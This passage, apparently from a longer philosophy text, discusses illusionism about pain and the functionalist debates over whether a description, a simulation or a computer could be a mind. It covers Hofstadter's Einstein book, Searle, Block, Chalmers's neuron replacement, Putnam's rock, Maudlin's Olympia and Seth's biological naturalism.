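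Derk Pereboom, another philosopher sympathetic to illusionism, thinks this gives up too much, because the illusion seems to people to have a feel of its own. He would call that feel a further illusion, and the series of illusions would stop where introspection stopped rather than continuing endlessly. Frankish (2016) agrees in *Not Disillusioned* that it would stop, but finds it odd that a representation of a feeling should seem to feel like the feeling itself. He suspects we expect this only because of the rough theory of illusions that Kammerer describes.

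*Not Disillusioned* also gives Dennett's argument that opponents of illusionism have trouble of their own. In some experiments, part of a picture repeatedly changes colour, with a blank screen between the changes, and people often don't notice. If this happened to you, would your experience change each time?

- If it did, your experience can change without your noticing, and perhaps it does so all the time.
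- If it changed only when you noticed, your experience seems to depend on your judgments, much as a character in a novel depends on what the author writes.
- If you don't know, it is hard to see what could settle the question.

Someone who believes that experience exists can probably accept the first answer. Schwitzgebel, for example, accepts that we make large mistakes about our experience, yet he does not doubt the clearest cases. But the first answer makes it harder to say that we are acquainted with all our experiences in a way that rules out error.

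### Whether pain would still matter

Strawson also thinks that if illusionists are right, there is no suffering and nobody has ever caused anybody pain. Frankish replies that illusionists explain what suffering is and don't deny it.

Kammerer, who is an illusionist himself, worries that there is still something to the objection. He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable. Piotr can't move or speak, and he goes back to sleep and remembers nothing. This seems terrible because of how it feels. He then imagines a zombie version of Piotr, whose brain does exactly the same things but who has no experience. Kammerer thinks that even if the zombie's state is bad, it would be an amazing coincidence if it were exactly as bad. So if illusionists are right that all of us are like the zombie, we may have to conclude that pain is less bad than we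 thought.

Frankish answers that when we imagine Piotr, we probably remember the worst pain we have ever had and imagine that his is like that or worse. If illusionism is true, the pain we remember was a very complicated set of reactions. When we imagine the zombie, we don't use our memory of pain. We picture a few reactions, such as wanting it to stop, and these naturally seem less terrible. If we could imagine every detail of the zombie's state, we would be imagining the same thing we imagined in Piotr's case.

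Frankish then reverses the example. If the feeling of pain is separate from all the reactions, we should be able to take the reactions away and leave the feeling. Piotr would then be calm and comfortable. He wouldn't want relief, attend to any part of his body, or believe he was in pain, but he would still be in agony. Frankish can't imagine this, and doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feeling.

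The reply works as a defence, because if illusionism is true, every pain anyone has ever pitied was the kind Frankish describes, and people were right to pity it. It won't persuade someone who thinks reactions to pain are bad only because of how they feel. Frankish holds that they are bad in themselves, since severe pain takes over a person's attention, disrupts her thoughts and makes her desperate for it to end. If the informed subject burned her hand while reading the screen, becoming an illusionist wouldn't make the burn any less distressing.

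## Whether a mind is the same thing as its description

Suppose a friend of the informed subject copies the complete account from her screen. He may then have a copy of her mind, or only a very long document about it.

People who say that the mind is "just information" or "just software" could mean any of these claims:

- A true description of a mind is itself a mind.
- Anything that carries out the process described is a mind.
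- A mind is the same thing as the content of its own self-model.

You can accept one of these and reject the others. For instance, a recipe isn't a cake, but following it properly produces one.

### Einstein's brain in a book

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", in the anthology *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), describes an enormous book with a page for every neuron in Einstein's brain. Each page lists the numbers that determine when the neuron fires, and the other neurons it affects. To talk to Einstein, you look up which cells in his ear your voice would have set off, turn to their pages, and work out which cells would fire next. You carry on until you reach the cells that controlled his mouth, and then you know what he would have said.

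Nothing like this happens while the book is on the shelf. The page for one neuron mentions other pages but has no effect on them, whereas in Einstein's head one neuron's firing made others fire. Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that experiences happen at particular times, such as a toothache at 12:05. Nothing happens in a closed book at 12:05. So the friend has only a description, which isn't a mind, however complete it is.

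Consulting the book adds a process that takes time, in which each step depends on the one before. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one second per page you would need about 2,700 years to go through the book once. If each pass covered a thousandth of a second of Einstein's life, one second would take you 2.7 million years. Maudlin considers a machine that takes one step every thousand years and lies in pieces between steps. He finds it "exceedingly odd" that such a thing could be conscious, but sees no way to turn the oddness into an objection.

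You wouldn't notice any of Einstein's thoughts while you turned the pages. In 1980 John Searle used a similar point to argue that programs don't produce understanding. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that nothing in the room does. Maudlin replies by supposing that carrying out a certain program produces a toothache, and that the man carries it out with cards. We wouldn't expect the man's own tooth to hurt. If there were a toothache, it would belong to another mind, which depended on the cards as his own mind depends on his neurons. So your not noticing Einstein's thoughts is no evidence that nobody is having them.

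It also matters how you consult a mind's description. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) presents a thought experiment in which a machine simulates conscious beings by writing rows of digits in sand. Afterwards its writing head passes over the finished rows without changing them. Perhaps the experiences happen again, although it's hard to see how a head that only turns a few gears could produce them. Or perhaps passing over the digits isn't enough to make them happen again.

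You could likewise write down every step of one conversation with Einstein and read the record from start to finish. You would go through the same cells in the same order, but you would be reciting a process that somebody carried out earlier. If somebody asked a different question, you would still get the same answer, whereas in the original book the question would have led you to different pages.

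### The model and its owner

A person's mind is not the content of her self-model. People who say that a person is a kind of story inside her own brain are mistaken if they mean that the story is her mind. The shopper who picked a pair of stockings because of its position thought she had picked it for its quality. If her mind were whatever her self-model represents, she would have picked the stockings for their quality, and she could never be wrong about herself.

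Graziano's attention schema represents awareness as a ghostly thing without weight or parts. Graziano doesn't think anything fits that description, so if the mind were the thing described, it wouldn't exist and couldn't make anyone reach for an apple. The brain process that does the representing, called the vehicle, exists and has effects, but it is only part of the informed subject's mind. Her brain also compares the signals from her cone cells, a process her self-model leaves out.

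Metzinger's claim that selves don't exist is more modest, because he still thinks that there is an organism that has the self-model.

### Storms and calculators

That leaves the claim that anything carrying out the described process is a mind. Philosophers call a version of this claim computational functionalism. Simmons (2026), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, summarises it as the view that "consciousness" names a class of patterns of information processing, which different materials could carry out.

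Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm makes nobody wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of a brain to be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* replies that some simulations are the real thing. A program that imitates a desk calculator really adds 2 and 2 when it returns 4, and digital money is real money, although nobody can eat a simulated tikka masala. A simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a thing but not its material. It therefore leaves out the moving air and water that make up a storm. Calculation consists only of an abstract pattern, so a program that reproduces the pattern is calculating.

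Searle assumes that minds are like storms, so his example doesn't show that a simulated mind isn't a mind. The calculator example doesn't show that it is one, either. We know what it takes to get wet and to add, so we can tell whether a simulation does either, but we have no agreed test for experience. Simmons thinks functionalists need one, because some patterns might only make observers think that a machine is conscious, and a functionalist could mistake such a pattern for consciousness.

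### The same answers without the process

A machine that gives the same answers as a person may produce them by a different process. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When you type something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested a similar machine in 1956.) It could discuss the apple as well as the informed subject does, without working anything out. Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

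Nobody could build Block's list. Even if a conversation could continue in only ten sensible ways at each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So if a real machine talks sensibly for an hour, we can be confident that it isn't using such a list. But the example still shows that having a mind depends on how a machine produces its answers, as well as on whether they are right. Functionalists accept this, and say that a mind needs the right internal organisation.

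### Replacing a brain cell by cell

The best-known argument that the right organisation is enough comes from *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1995). Applied to the informed subject, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have exactly the same organisation as her brain and have no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn her brain into that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did.
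3. Because the organisation stays the same, she behaves the same at every stage. She goes on saying that the apple is a lovely bright red, and she goes on believing it.
4. Somewhere along the way, her experience either vanishes all at once or fades.
5. It is hard to believe that it vanishes all at once, because then replacing a single cell would switch off everything she experiences.
6. It is hard to believe that it fades, because halfway through she would be seeing a dull pink and sincerely judging it to be bright red, although she is attentive and her reasoning is working normally.
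7. So the silicon system probably has experience after all.

Chalmers has a similar argument against the idea that the silicon system might have different experiences. In it, she has both a natural and a silicon circuit for colour, with a switch between them. If one produced red and the other green, the apple would change colour for her whenever somebody flipped the switch, and she would never notice.

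Chalmers concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Because he is a dualist, he attributes this to a law of nature rather than concluding that experience *is* organisation.

The sixth step is the easiest to doubt, since people do misjudge their experience and miss changes in pictures. But they mostly make these mistakes about things they aren't attending to, and the informed subject is staring at the apple. Anyone who rejects the step has to say that the subject could be badly wrong about her clearest experience. Illusionists are willing to say that, but most people who think silicon can't be conscious would not say it.

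The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts the second step. Besides passing on signals, neurons respond to chemicals around them, and some of their firing may help clear away waste. A chip that copied all of this might need something like a metabolism. If Seth is right, surgeons could never complete the operation with ordinary chips. That would remove an argument for conscious silicon, but it wouldn't show that silicon can't be conscious.

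### Whether a rock runs a program

The claim that anything that carries out the process is a mind also depends on what counts as carrying it out. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its molecules must match the program. If they are right, either walls have minds or running a program is not enough to have a mind.

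A lamp with a button has two states, off and on. Pressing the button changes the state, which otherwise stays the same. Beside the lamp, a rock is warming in the sun. We can count the rock as "off" at 15.0° and 15.3°, and as "on" at 15.1° and 15.2°.

| Time | Lamp | Button in the next minute | Rock | Rock's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Off | Pressed | 15.0° | Off |
| 12:01 | On | Not pressed | 15.1° | On |
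| 12:02 | On | Pressed | 15.2° | On |
| 12:03 | Off | | 15.3° | Off |

The labels match the lamp perfectly, so the rock appears to be running the lamp's program. Anyone could do the same for a longer program by listing more temperatures.

Chalmers answers in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012) that a system carries out a computation only if its causes and effects have the same structure as the computation. The match therefore has to hold for what would have happened under other conditions as well as for what did happen. If nobody had pressed the button at 12:00, the lamp would have stayed off. The rock would still have warmed to 15.1°, which counts as "on", so the rock isn't running the lamp's program.

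Chalmers later found that this requirement isn't enough for programs that take no input. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where you set it would meet the requirement for any simple program of that kind, if you chose the labels cleverly. The states of an interesting computation have many parts, like the cells of a computer's memory, so Chalmers also requires each part to match a separate part of the object, and these parts to affect each other in the right way. A rock still carries out some computations, such as the one with a single state that never changes, but hardly anyone thinks those matter for having a mind.

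By this standard, someone who consults the Einstein book is carrying out the process in it, and someone who reads out the record of a conversation isn't.

### Olympia

Maudlin had already argued that a requirement about what *would* have happened gets functionalists into trouble. He thinks they can't consistently hold all of these claims:

- **Sufficiency.** For any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program that produces it in any machine that runs it on the right data.
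- **Necessity.** Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- **Supervenience.** What someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity going on at that time. An object that does nothing and affects nothing makes no difference.

To show the conflict, he starts with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each of which is either full or empty. As she runs, she goes from trough to trough, checks the water, and sometimes fills or drains a trough. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, to do the same job as lazily as possible:

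1. Note the order in which Klara visits the troughs, and what she does to each one.
2. Rearrange the troughs so that they stand in that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, put another trough at the second place and join the two with a pipe.
3. Build an arm that travels along the row, filling and draining the troughs just as Klara did. The arm doesn't check the water, so by itself it isn't running the program.
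4. Put a copy of Klara beside each trough, frozen at that stage of the run by a block of wood in its gears. Attach the block by a chain to a float in the trough. If the water is ever at the wrong level, the float moves, the block comes out, and that copy takes over from the arm.

Olympia now does what the program requires no matter what is in the troughs, so she is running it. If somebody starts her with the right water, sufficiency implies that there is a toothache. But the floats and the copies of Klara stay still, so all that happens is that an arm passes along a row of troughs. Necessity implies that the arm would produce no toothache by itself, and supervenience implies that the motionless copies can't make a difference.

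Maudlin makes the difference smaller still. Suppose a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy without touching them. The copies would now jam if they ever had to take over, so Olympia is no longer running the program. The toothache should stop, although every moving part moves exactly as before. Maudlin also imagines researchers who record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing, although a connection that played no part in either period was cut in between. Surely nobody would infer that the person was conscious in the first period but not the second.

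Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm, which is a method for computing something, with the computation a machine actually carries out. If experience depends only on that computation, it needn't depend on idle machinery. But then a functionalist has to explain why the arm's movements count as that computation, even though the arm would have moved the same way whatever was in the troughs.

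Functionalists could give up supervenience instead. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory in effect does so. On that theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if it has been disabled. Defenders of the theory have to accept the surprising answer about the cut connection.

Maudlin draws the more limited conclusion that running a program isn't enough for a mind, although a mind may need that kind of structure. On his view, the activity in the system has to be what supports the mind. This is compatible with Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons, because signals would pass between the chips of a silicon brain as they did between the cells of the original. So the most defensible version of the claim is that a system is a mind if its parts actually affect each other in the way the description specifies.

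### Brains and digital machines

It isn't obvious whether a computer could meet that condition. If someone ran the informed subject's account as a simulation, the numbers for her neurons would be stored in the computer's memory while processors updated them in batches. Chalmers thinks this could be enough, since the numbers would still depend on each other as her neurons do. In Tononi's theory, the answer depends on the physical connections in the hardware, which are very different from those in her brain.

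In 2025 Seth argued against conscious computers on other grounds, and called his position biological naturalism. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but nobody can separate the two in a brain, where cells change physically as they work. Timing also matters to a brain, whereas an algorithm only fixes the order of its steps. Someone who took 2.7 million years to work through one second of Einstein's thinking would still be following the algorithm correctly. Seth also thinks that experience is rooted in how a brain regulates its body, down to keeping cells alive.

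The first two points show that brains don't work like computers, but that doesn't mean computers can't be conscious, just as aeroplanes can fly without working like birds. The point about life gives a positive reason to think that computers lack something, and every conscious creature we know of is alive. But these creatures have much else in common, and we can't yet tell which of their shared features matter. If what matters is regulating a body that could fail, a machine might do that too.

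Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further and hold that only living things can be subjects of experience. They conclude that we may unplug an AI that begs to stay on. They use "consciousness" to mean the process of living through things as an organism, which continues in dreamless sleep, rather than what an experience is like. In that sense a machine that isn't alive isn't conscious, but this doesn't settle whether there is something it is like to be the machine. If there were, they say, it would be so unlike our experience that we should call it something else.

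*From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Seth also co-wrote, offers a way to calculate how likely it is that a system is conscious, given which level of detail you think matters and how you read the evidence. For current language models, the results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how much depends on whether you think a mind is more like a storm or a calculation.

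### "We know how it works, so it isn't conscious"

People often dismiss the question more quickly when it's about machines. They say a language model can't be conscious because it only multiplies numbers and we know how it works.

The informed subject can apply this argument to herself. She knows how she works, down to the cause of every word she says about the apple. If knowing how something works showed that it had no experience, she would have to conclude that she has none, while her neighbours would count as conscious until someone explained them too. An illusionist might accept that neither she nor the machine has felt redness, but for a different reason, which would apply to her neighbours even before anyone explained them.

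The premise is also doubtful for language models. Knowing that a model multiplies numbers is like knowing the rule of the Game of Life without knowing what a given pattern will do. Researchers have worked out only part of what goes on inside these models.

Sometimes, though, learning how a thing works gives us a reason to change our minds about it, as finding the phone did for the man who thought he heard a wasp. If a doll says "I'm hungry" and you find a recording inside, you stop taking the words as a sign of hunger, because the doll would say them whether or not it was hungry.

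So we have to look at what the explanation contains. If a language model says it sees red only because people wrote such sentences in its training texts, its words are poor evidence that it does. They would be better evidence if they depended on a process in the model that did what colour vision does for the informed subject. Neither finding would settle whether the model has any experience, since something can have experiences and say nothing true about them.

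The parity between her and a machine is no reason to think the machine is conscious. We understand the lamp with the button completely, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. When the friend reads her account at home, he won't find the redness in it either, but he has other reasons to believe she sees it, since she is built like him and he knows what red looks like. He would have much less reason to believe this of a machine that works very differently, even if he understood every part of it.
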